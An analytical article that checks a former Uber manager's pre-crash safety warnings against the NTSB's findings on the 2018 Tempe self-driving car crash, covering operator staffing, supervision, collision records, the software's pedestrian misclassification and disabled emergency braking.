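# Robbie Miller's warnings to Uber compared with the NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash

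## Miller's email, the Tempe crash and the federal investigation

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) was the part of the ride-hailing company Uber that built and tested self-driving vehicles. It started in 2015, with headquarters in Pittsburgh, and by early 2018 it employed more than 1,000 people. Its test cars drove on public roads under the control of an automated driving system (ADS), the company's own experimental combination of sensors, computers and software. An employee in the driver's seat, the operator, watched the road and took over when needed. (The press usually says "backup driver" or "safety driver".)

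On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the unit, emailed its leaders about safety problems in the test programme. Five days later one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the crash and adopted its final report on 19 November 2019.

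Miller sent his email before anyone had died, and based it on what he had seen and heard as an Uber employee. The federal investigators were explaining one crash after it happened, using the car's data and the company's records. Comparing his email with their findings shows how much of what went wrong he had already described.

### The email

The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, placed Miller in Uber's testing-operations group, while Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, described him as the head of self-driving truck operations. The two descriptions are compatible, because Uber ATG worked on heavy trucks as well as cars. He therefore probably wrote about the car fleet as a colleague rather than as its manager. He had also worked on Google's self-driving cars, the project that became Waymo, and in the email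 he compared Uber with what he had known there.

Miller left Uber three days after sending the email, according to The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, which would be two days before Herzberg's death. By 2019 he was chief safety officer at a Californian company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, and was publicly warning that road tests of self-driving cars endangered pedestrians, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). That job gave him a commercial interest in the argument, since his new employer was working on a more modest technology than the one he criticised. This is a reason to treat his later statements with care, but a weaker reason to doubt an internal email he sent to seven people at Uber.

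Those seven were Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The main points of the 890-word email follow. The first five come from a passage that Gizmodo reproduced and are in Miller's order. Any item based on a reporter's paraphrase includes the outlet's name.

1. The cars are "routinely in accidents resulting in damage".
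2. The usual cause is "poor behavior of the operator or the AV technology" (AV meaning autonomous vehicle).
3. The rate is too high, with a car damaged "nearly every other day in February" and a collision of some kind every 15,000 miles.
4. Operators who repeatedly drive badly rarely lose their jobs.
5. Several operators seem to have had no proper vetting or training.
6. Operators have to take control from the ADS every one to three miles, in the summary by the trade news site Smart Cities Dive.
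7. Each car should carry two drivers, in the summary by The Verge Today (2018).
8. One near collision waited two weeks for a proper investigation, again according to The Verge Today.
9. A car drove along a sidewalk, an incident "essentially ignored" until Miller raised it himself, whereas at Waymo he would have expected such behaviour to ground the fleet, possibly for weeks.
10. Uber could cut the fleet by as much as 85 percent without slowing the software's development, in The Verge Today's paraphrase, because the cars already collected "more than enough data".
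11. The unit needs to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", as Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quoted him.

Some items on the list are factual claims, such as the collision rate, that an investigator could check against company records. Others are recommendations, which an investigator can support only indirectly, by finding that Uber lacked what Miller recommended and that its absence mattered.

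### Publication and Uber's response

The email stayed inside Uber for nine months, until The Information published it on 10 December 2018 with an article by Amir Efrati. The timing was awkward for Uber. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) noted that news of Uber's confidential filing to sell shares to the public had come out days earlier. Waymo had also just launched a commercial robotaxi service in Arizona, where Uber had planned one of its own.

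Efrati's outlet reportedly corroborated the email's assertions with 15 former Uber employees and five current ones. The coverage does not break down who confirmed what, so the total supports the general picture better than it supports any single figure, such as the 15,000 miles. Some of the follow-up reporting also contains wrong dates. The Week put the email in February, and the headline on Sherman's article put the crash in April.

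Uber gave several outlets the same statement about "safely and responsibly returning to the road in self-driving mode". It promised to resume road tests only after making key safety improvements and obtaining authorisation from Pennsylvania's transport department. In the statement, Uber neither confirmed nor denied any specific claim in Miller's email. According to Corbett, Uber added that its internal safety review after the crash had included the information in the email. This suggests that the company thought his points worth examining, though not necessarily that it agreed with them. The email's recipients reportedly never answered Miller directly, and his own manager told him only that the team would look into the matter.

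Uber ATG put its cars back on public roads in self-driving mode on 20 December 2018, ten days after publication. It kept them to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

### The crash

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 modified by Uber ATG was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe, and the ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez was the only operator in the car, because Uber ATG had stopped using a second operator the previous autumn. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Herzberg was crossing the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue on foot, where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds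 before impact, at about 350 feet, but the ADS kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed to leave the emergency response to the operator. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Herzberg died at the scene, and Vasquez was unhurt.

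### The NTSB's role and its conclusions

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It does not regulate vehicles or driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a separate federal agency, sets vehicle safety standards, and the states regulate driving on their roads. The NTSB also does not assign fault or legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. In its formal statement of "probable cause", the NTSB describes what led to a crash and adds the factors that contributed.

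Uber ATG, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation. Noah Zych, Uber ATG's head of system safety, belonged to the NTSB group that examined the company's operations. Uber ATG's participation gave investigators sensor data and video that only the company held. It also means that much of what the NTSB recorded about Uber ATG's practices came from the company itself, which is relevant wherever Miller's account and the company's figures disagree.

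On 5 November 2019 the NTSB opened its docket, the public file of evidence in the case. Fortune (2019) reported that the docket ran to more than 400 pages and did not assign a cause. Two weeks later the board ruled on the cause, listing the operator's role first. The probable cause was her failure to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the ADS "because she was ...".

The board then named three contributing factors at Uber ATG: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The board attributed all three factors to the company's inadequate "safety culture", the shared values, attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation manages safety. It added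 two factors from outside the company: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The evidence for the operator's distraction is strong. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report events to the ADS, but the tablet's log showed no such interaction. Cabin video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators concluded from the curve of the road, the lighting and braking tests that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

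The probable cause does not clear the company. The NTSB described the operator's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber ATG had neither adequately recognised that risk nor developed effective measures against it. In this account, a test programme has to plan for lapses like the operator's. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a concurring statement and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

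### Did the investigators use the email?

Landsberg did not mention that someone inside Uber had come close to predicting the crash. Miller's email had been public for almost a year by then, but the final report does not name him or mention the email. Both are also missing from the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the docket document on Uber ATG's policies, training and safety culture, where one would most expect to find them. Its nine listed attachments include the company's rules for operators, its disciplinary policy and an outside review of its safety culture, but no email from Miller.

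The NTSB did not cite the email in its final report or present any finding there as based on it. The docket is large, though, and the email's absence from these documents does not prove that the investigators never saw it.

Some of Miller's points may have reached the NTSB indirectly, without his name attached. Uber said that its internal review had included the contents of his email, and the NTSB's investigators examined the results of both that review and the outside one. Where Miller and the NTSB agree, their conclusions may therefore not always be fully independent. However, the main findings about the crash rest on vehicle data, cabin video, interviews and company records, which would have existed even if Miller had written nothing.

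### How to compare them

Three questions apply to each of Miller's points: whether the NTSB found the same condition at Uber ATG, whether it tied that condition to Herzberg's death, and, if it didn't find the condition, whether it had looked for it. A point counts as borne out if the NTSB found the same condition, whether or not that condition helped cause the crash.

The first two questions need to be kept apart because the NTSB kept them apart. Drug testing is an example, though it is not among Miller's reported complaints. Uber ATG had a policy of testing its operators for drugs, but investigators found that it applied the policy only sporadically. Vasquez never took a drug test for the company, even after the crash. The board treated this as a sign of a poor safety culture, but it also concluded that operator impairment was not a factor in the crash. If Miller had complained about drug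 testing, he would have been right about the company, but the lapse would still have played no direct part in the crash. The board often marked this distinction in the wording of its findings, saying that some conditions "contributed to the crash" while others only increased the risks of testing on public roads.

The easiest question to forget is whether the NTSB examined a given point at all. Miller was writing about the whole test programme, including incidents unrelated to Tempe, and the investigators were not tasked with checking his email. Their silence on one of his points therefore usually neither supports nor contradicts him. The two accounts conflict only if an NTSB finding or figure covers the same thing over the same period, and even then Miller and the NTSB may have counted differently. Points known only from a reporter's paraphrase need an even wider margin for error, since a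 small change of wording can make a match look closer than it was.

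## The backup drivers: how many, how trained, how supervised

Miller complained that each car carried only one operator, that several operators seemed unfit for the job, and that bad drivers were rarely removed. The NTSB examined the same workforce in detail, and its findings match his first complaint more closely than the other two.

### One operator or two

Until autumn 2017, Uber ATG required two operators in a test car whenever the ADS was driving. The "pilot", in the driver's seat, monitored the ADS and took over if it did anything unsafe, such as running a red light or straying into another lane. The second operator, in the front passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unexpected manoeuvres and anything else the engineers might want to know about. According to the NTSB's operations report, the second operator also called out road signs, helped to navigate and kept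 in touch with the base. Operators trained for both seats.

Uber ATG merged the two jobs during September and October 2017, about five months before the crash. It had fitted a tablet over Volvo's own screen in the middle of the dashboard, and an operator could use it to log an event with one or two touches while the car was moving. The company told investigators that the tablet made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The Tempe centre had 40 cars and 254 operators, divided into ten teams. An average team could take out 25 cars with one operator in each, or 12 with two.

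Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) suggested, based on Miller's email and other reports, that the unit's leaders may have dropped the second operator to log more miles and create an impression of progress. Uber ATG never conceded that motive, though more cars on the road would normally mean more miles. Landsberg offered another explanation in his concurring statement, writing that the company decided it could do without an observer because "everything was going so well". He said that management, too, had shown automation complacency. It is doubtful that everything was going well. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that for more than a year before the crash Uber's cars had failed more often than its competitors', and that the company had meanwhile reduced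 some safety precautions.

Miller wanted the driver to concentrate on the road while a passenger monitored the software and logged its mistakes, according to a summary by the technology publisher Packt. He was asking Uber ATG to bring back an arrangement it had abandoned months before.

The NTSB agreed with him in substance. It accepted that the tablet had simplified the logging, but found that the sole operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. It also found that Uber ATG had removed a backup layer of protection when it dropped the second operator, who could notice a hazard and act on it, and would also remind the driver of what the job required. Two months after the crash, Lina Karam, a computer engineering professor at Arizona State University, had told the radio station KJZZ (2018) that Uber relied on an attentive operator in emergencies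 while requiring the same person to monitor data, "which then requires them to be inattentive".

On the night of the crash the extra workload probably made no difference. Vasquez last used the tablet about 19 minutes before the impact, and nothing on it required her attention after that. The lack of a second operator is more likely to have mattered, but the NTSB did not claim that one would have prevented the crash. It considered what an attentive driver or Volvo's own braking system could have done, but made no such estimate for a second operator. A second operator busy with a laptop might also have missed Herzberg, but Vasquez seems less likely to have streamed a television show for 39 minutes next to a colleague whom the company encouraged to report rule-breaking.

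When Uber ATG resumed road tests in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and renamed them "mission specialists". The specialist in the passenger seat logged events and also monitored the road and the ADS, which left the driver free to watch. This went beyond Pennsylvania's new testing guidance, which called for a second operator only at speeds above 25 mph, Uber ATG's own limit at the time, and even then accepted enhanced training for a single operator instead. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. By the time of the NTSB's report, every developer testing in the state was using two operators.

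The evidence therefore supports Miller's point about the second operator, and Uber adopted his remedy. The link to Herzberg's death is less direct. The NTSB wrote that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of poor supervision, which it listed among the contributing factors.

### Vetting and training

"Several of the drivers appear to not have been properly vetted or trained," Miller wrote, as Gizmodo quoted him. The Information, which broke the story, and Fortune (2018) both dropped "several" and "appear" and reported him as saying that the backup drivers lacked proper training. His actual claim is more modest and harder to refute, since a company can have sensible hiring rules and still make several bad hires.

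Uber ATG's hiring rules for backup drivers were reasonable on paper. Applicants had an interview and took a written test of driving knowledge, and an outside firm checked them for criminal records. They had to be at least 21 with three years' driving experience, or at least 23 with one year. The company rejected anyone with more than three minor traffic violations or any major one in the past three years, or a serious one, such as drunk driving, in the past seven. The cars were too light to require a commercial driving licence.

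Vasquez met these standards. She had four violations in the ten years before the crash, but only two, both for speeding, were in the three years before Uber ATG hired her on 23 June 2017. The most serious of the four, driving on a suspended, revoked or cancelled licence, was in 2008.

New operators then took a course of at least three weeks. The first week covered company policy and handling the car. In the second, trainees learned how to operate the ADS and what its limits were. They also drove on a closed course among obstacles that included motorised pedestrian dummies, some of them jaywalking. They had to pass a written test and a driving test before spending another week on public roads with a mentor, who could approve them or ask for more training. Vasquez completed the course. By the night of the crash she had 152 hours' experience with the ADS driving and had completed the Tempe route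 73 times in that mode.

Uber ATG had never disciplined her, and it gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, when she was starting to work alone. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and "initiative/ownership", none of which measured whether she watched the road.

The NTSB concluded that driver licensing, experience and knowledge of the automated driving system were not factors in the crash. That goes against Miller's complaint as a description of Vasquez, who had been trained. But the published parts of his email do not name her. The NTSB did not audit the fitness of the other 253 operators in Tempe, or of those in other cities, and any of them could have been among the "several" drivers he complained about.

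The investigators did find one gap in the vetting that went well beyond Vasquez. Uber ATG's policy required a drug test before employment, but the company had tested only people who started by May 2017. Vasquez started a month later and was not tested, nor was anyone else hired between then and the crash. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that Uber admitted it had never done any drug tests. The NTSB's operations report contradicts this and is the better source.) The reported email does not indicate that Miller had drug tests in mind, but failing to do a required check on every recent hire is a vetting problem, however good the hires were.

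The evidence about training is weaker. After the crash, Uber ATG's internal review recommended revising how operators were selected and trained to ensure a high enough standard. The company introduced 30 hours of instruction and assessment before anyone could operate a test car on the road, with more material on distraction and fatigue, and required existing operators to take at least 30 additional hours. It also added a medical examination and annual recertification. These changes give Miller only limited support, because a company might improve its training even if its operators were already competent, particularly after a death. His point about training therefore remains largely untested, although his point about vetting is partly borne out.

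### Dismissals for poor driving

Miller also wrote that "repeated infractions for poor driving rarely results in termination". Uber ATG's written policy defined three levels of infraction.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Hitting a kerb | Remedial training |
| Serious | Speeding, running a red light | Possible remedial training; discipline up to dismissal for further infractions within 90 days |
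| Critical | Drugs, physical use of a phone, reckless driving that leads to an accident or near miss | Dismissal |

The only figures the NTSB published on how the company applied the policy are about phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG reviewed video from inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

These figures can support either side. Half of the offenders lost their jobs, which is more often than "rarely". But the other half kept theirs, even though physical use of a phone was a critical infraction for which the policy prescribed dismissal. This may be partly because the company's rules conflicted. Its separate phone policy said only that a violation "could" lead to discipline up to and including dismissal.

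Phone use is different from poor driving, and most poor driving would have counted as negligence or a serious infraction. The policy prescribed retraining first at those levels, which would partly explain a low dismissal rate. But Miller was complaining about repeat offenders. Testing his claim would require knowing how many operators had several such infractions and how many of them lost their jobs, and the NTSB published neither number. The phone cases show that Uber ATG could be lenient even about conduct it classed as critical, which makes his claim more believable but doesn't confirm it.

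The 18 are also a minimum, because they include only the people the company caught.

### The cameras

Each test car had a camera pointed at the operator. Uber ATG told investigators that managers looked at random samples of the video to check that operators were following the rules. It could not document how often they did this because it had kept records only when a check found an infraction. It acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Tempe had 16 supervisors for its 254 operators. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention having done so.

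This made the loss of the second operator more harmful than it may have seemed. If managers mostly checked video after a report, they depended on someone to make one, and the colleague in the next seat was best placed to see an operator using a phone. Once operators worked alone, such reports were likely to become rarer. No colleague ever reported Vasquez, who had started working alone on 25 October 2017.

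The video from the night of the crash shows how much a check could have revealed. About 15 minutes before setting off, Vasquez took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. The car was then moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reports that Tempe police counted more than 200 downward glances in 22 minutes, a similar rate.

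The police concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road. She later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, according to the human-factors website Visual Expert.

The NTSB was slightly more cautious than the police, finding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Its estimate of two to four seconds of reaction time depends on when the operator would have noticed Herzberg. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet away, and by then she had entered the neighbouring lane and was within a normal field of view. Full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, so an operator who first saw her when the car reached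 the straight would have had about two seconds to react, and one who saw her as early as the radar did would have had three and a half.

If anything, this underestimates the time available, because the NTSB subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds as though the car would stay at full speed while braking. From 44 mph, at the braking rate police measured on that road, it would have stopped in about 70 feet.

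### Automation complacency

Miller blamed the fleet's accidents partly on poor operators, a problem managers could address by choosing operators better and dismissing the worst. The NTSB's explanation, automation complacency, is harder for managers to address because it affects good operators too. As the system they monitor improves, they become more likely to miss the failure that matters. The NTSB cited research on this from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and concluded that humans are "very poor at this task".

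The danger was already known. In 2017, the year Uber ATG removed its second operators, the NTSB published a report on a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, whose probable cause included a driver's overreliance on automation. Uber ATG's operators were supposed to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them vigilant, but supervisors rarely watched the video, so they could not know whether operators did this.

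Ian Bennett, a former operator who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh from 2016 to 2017, described the same effect. In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, he said that "it was easy to get complacent with the system", especially after months in which nothing dramatic had happened. A takeover every one to three miles, Miller's reported figure, would seem likely to keep operators alert, but conditions on the Tempe loop may have differed from the fleet's average. Uber ATG's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and on the night of the crash the ADS had been in control for 19 minutes without a takeover.

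It is debatable how much complacency explains about Vasquez. The human-factors specialist Marc Green objects to the concept of "automation complacency" as folk psychology that puts the fault inside the operator's head. In *Death By Uber 4*, he credits the NTSB with recognising that repeated uneventful runs inevitably wear down vigilance, but criticises it for naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He has a point about the order of blame, because if such lapses are predictable, it is at least as natural to begin with the company that designed the job as with the person doing it.

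The record also makes it hard to excuse Vasquez completely. Her account began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that drive cannot be why she started. Complacency built up over her 73 earlier runs could explain it, and this was Landsberg's view. The NTSB called the 26.5-second look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also treated her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. The two descriptions are compatible, because she chose to watch the show and months of uneventful driving probably made that choice seem safe.

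Uber ATG later relied less on its backup drivers' willpower. It cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2. It also installed cameras that detect when the backup driver has looked away from the road for several seconds, sound a chime, and send a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. This system would almost certainly have sounded the chime when Vasquez looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, more than 20 minutes before the car reached Herzberg.

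## The collision record and the disabled emergency braking

Miller's two figures for the fleet's collisions, a car damaged "nearly every other day in February" 2018 and a hit every 15,000 miles, are reasonably consistent. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in the 28-day month, and at one per 15,000 miles, the fleet would have driven about 210,000 miles. Uber's reported mileage was somewhat higher, at a million miles in self-driving mode every 100 days, or 280,000 miles in 28 days (Streetsblog 2018, citing Forbes).

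Streetsblog's dates are less reliable than the pace it gives for the fleet's mileage. It said the fleet passed two million miles in September 2017, but Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* put the total at just over one million at about that time, a year after Uber began offering rides in Pittsburgh. Streetsblog's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) put the total at about three million by the time of the Tempe crash. An increase from one million to three million in about six months is roughly 300,000 miles every four weeks, close to the Forbes figure.

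At 280,000 miles a month, Miller's rate would mean about 19 hits in February rather than 14. The difference is small, given that he used round numbers and wrote "nearly". This rough agreement makes it less likely that he was exaggerating wildly, but it doesn't confirm either figure, because he may have calculated one from the other.

### The NTSB's count

Uber ATG gave investigators its records of the fleet's crashes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the investigation docket, counts 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not including the crash that killed Herzberg.

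| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the test car | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car struck something | 2 |
| A passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car | 2 |

In one of the two cases where the test car hit something, it struck a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

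These numbers are far below Miller's. A hit every 15,000 miles would add up to 200 over three million miles, more than five times the NTSB's total. The NTSB's count averages about two incidents a month, while Miller's was about 14 for February alone.

Manual driving probably explains much of the gap. The NTSB counted only incidents in self-driving mode, while Miller wrote about "the cars" in general and partly blamed the operators. The ADS worked only on mapped routes, so operators had to drive manually everywhere else, including when they mapped new routes. They also drove manually inside the company's terminals. If an operator backed a car into a post, Miller would presumably have counted it, but the NTSB would not.

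The two counts may also differ in how much damage an incident needed to be included. IEEE Spectrum described most of the 37 as "minor rear-end fender-benders", and the list includes vandalism, so Uber ATG recorded some minor damage. But its crash records may have left out scraped wheels and clipped kerbs.

The records may also have been incomplete. Morris reported that a car in self-driving mode "crashed into another vehicle" in Pittsburgh a few days before Herzberg's death, and that nobody had yet determined who was at fault. Neither the collision with the bollard nor the one with the parked car fits that description. Either Uber ATG classed the Pittsburgh collision as one in which the other vehicle struck the test car, or its records omitted it.

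Miller's figures and the NTSB's could therefore both be correct, but they disagree more sharply about causes. Miller wrote that the damage was "usually" the fault of the operator or the technology, but in 33 of the NTSB's 37 cases another vehicle hit the test car. That counts against his claim, at least for self-driving mode, but it isn't conclusive. A car that brakes for no visible reason is easy to run into, and Uber ATG told investigators that it worried about false alarms causing "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The NTSB did not publish the causes of the 25 rear-end crashes, so it is unclear how many, if any, the ADS provoked.

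A single death in three million miles is too little data to establish a death rate for Uber's fleet or to judge how safe it was. Streetsblog nonetheless compared the fleet's record with the US average of one death for every 86 million miles.

### How often operators took over

The reported rate of one takeover every one to three miles may not be Miller's figure. Smart Cities Dive attributes it to his email without quoting him, and it does not appear in the passages Gizmodo quotes or in Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*. The Information had also interviewed current and former employees, one of whom may have supplied the figure.

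The claim is plausible regardless of who supplied it. Leaked company documents from March 2017 showed a takeover about every 0.8 miles, according to Fortune (2017). A year later, Uber was "struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per 'intervention'" in Arizona, according to a press report quoted in Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018).

The figures may be based on different kinds of takeover. After taking over, an operator could choose between two labels on the tablet, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, usually odd behaviour by the ADS. Counting every takeover would give a much shorter distance between takeovers than counting only the serious ones. This also complicates comparisons with competitors. Waymo reported 0.2 takeovers per 1,000 miles in California in 2016, or one every 5,000 miles, but Fortune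 pointed out that many of Uber's miles were in central Pittsburgh, arguably a harder place to drive.

### From detection to impact

The best evidence for Miller's claim that the technology caused accidents is the Tempe crash. The ADS reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and it was working as Uber ATG had designed it when it failed to recognise the danger in time.

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its previously detected positions, called its tracking history, and a likely goal based on its classification. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

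The weakness was that when an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as though the object had just appeared. The NTSB reconstructed how this affected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
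| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel alongside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

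Uber ATG's software also did not properly account for jaywalking. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict from their observed movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The NTSB's final report is inconsistent about why the automated driving system (ADS) failed to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. One passage attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk. According to another, the ADS could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The second explanation fits the rest of the NTSB's description better, but it leaves the misclassification largely unexplained.

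Uber ATG had good reason to expect people to cross there. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and the company trained them for such encounters. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but a brick pattern beside the crash site looked like a path. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch, though a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers.

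The NTSB criticized Uber ATG because it "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The agency did not expect an experimental system to be free of errors. Its criticism supports Miller's general complaint about "the AV technology," but that phrase is so broad that almost any fault in the ADS would have matched it.

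### Three braking decisions

After the NTSB's preliminary report in 2018, Andrew J. Hawkins, a transportation editor, wrote that Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking "to prevent erratic driving". This combines three separate decisions: Uber ATG delayed hard braking by its own ADS, barred the ADS from braking hard when that would only soften an impact, and switched off Volvo's factory braking system. Concern about erratic driving explains the delay, but Uber ATG and Volvo gave different reasons for switching off the factory system.

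The ADS held back its planned braking for one second when avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit means that the brakes come on gradually. Uber ATG called the delay "action suppression". During that second, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could also take over, but the ADS gave no alert when the delay began.

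Uber ATG said it introduced the delay because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous, and the NTSB accepted that a momentary delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". But the delay made the company rely heavily on the operator to be watching the road already.

The restriction on softening an impact took effect after the one-second delay. If the ADS could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked; otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In Tempe it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that this restriction increased the risks of testing on public roads. False alarms are a weaker justification for the restriction than for the delay, because the ADS had already spent a second checking the hazard.

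Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB), part of a package called City Safety, was separate from the ADS. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake by itself. It was available when an operator drove the car manually, but switched off whenever the ADS took control. Volvo had given Uber ATG the access it needed to set this up.

Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Both problems were solvable. By the time tests resumed nine months after the crash, Uber ATG had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system took priority.

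The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy", meaning backup protection in case another layer fails. In some respects, the ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it had replaced. The NTSB wrote that both the loss of this redundancy and the restriction on softening an impact increased the risks of testing, but it did not list either separately among the factors that contributed to the crash.

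The published excerpts of Miller's email do not mention any of the three decisions. He may have known about them, but his criticism of "the AV technology" is too vague to count as a warning about the brakes.

### Would braking have saved Herzberg?

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed the driver did nothing, so these results do not include any benefit from the warning.

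Volvo's results warrant caution because the company had an interest in showing that its product would have worked, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The results are also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. The system worked for pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph at 1.4 seconds, and even a 30 mph reduction would have left it at nearly 14 mph, not below 10.

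Physical tests give Volvo some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course using the same car model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP found that another Volvo with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph, slower than the car in Tempe was travelling. Volvo's system would therefore very probably have made the crash less severe, and may well have prevented it.

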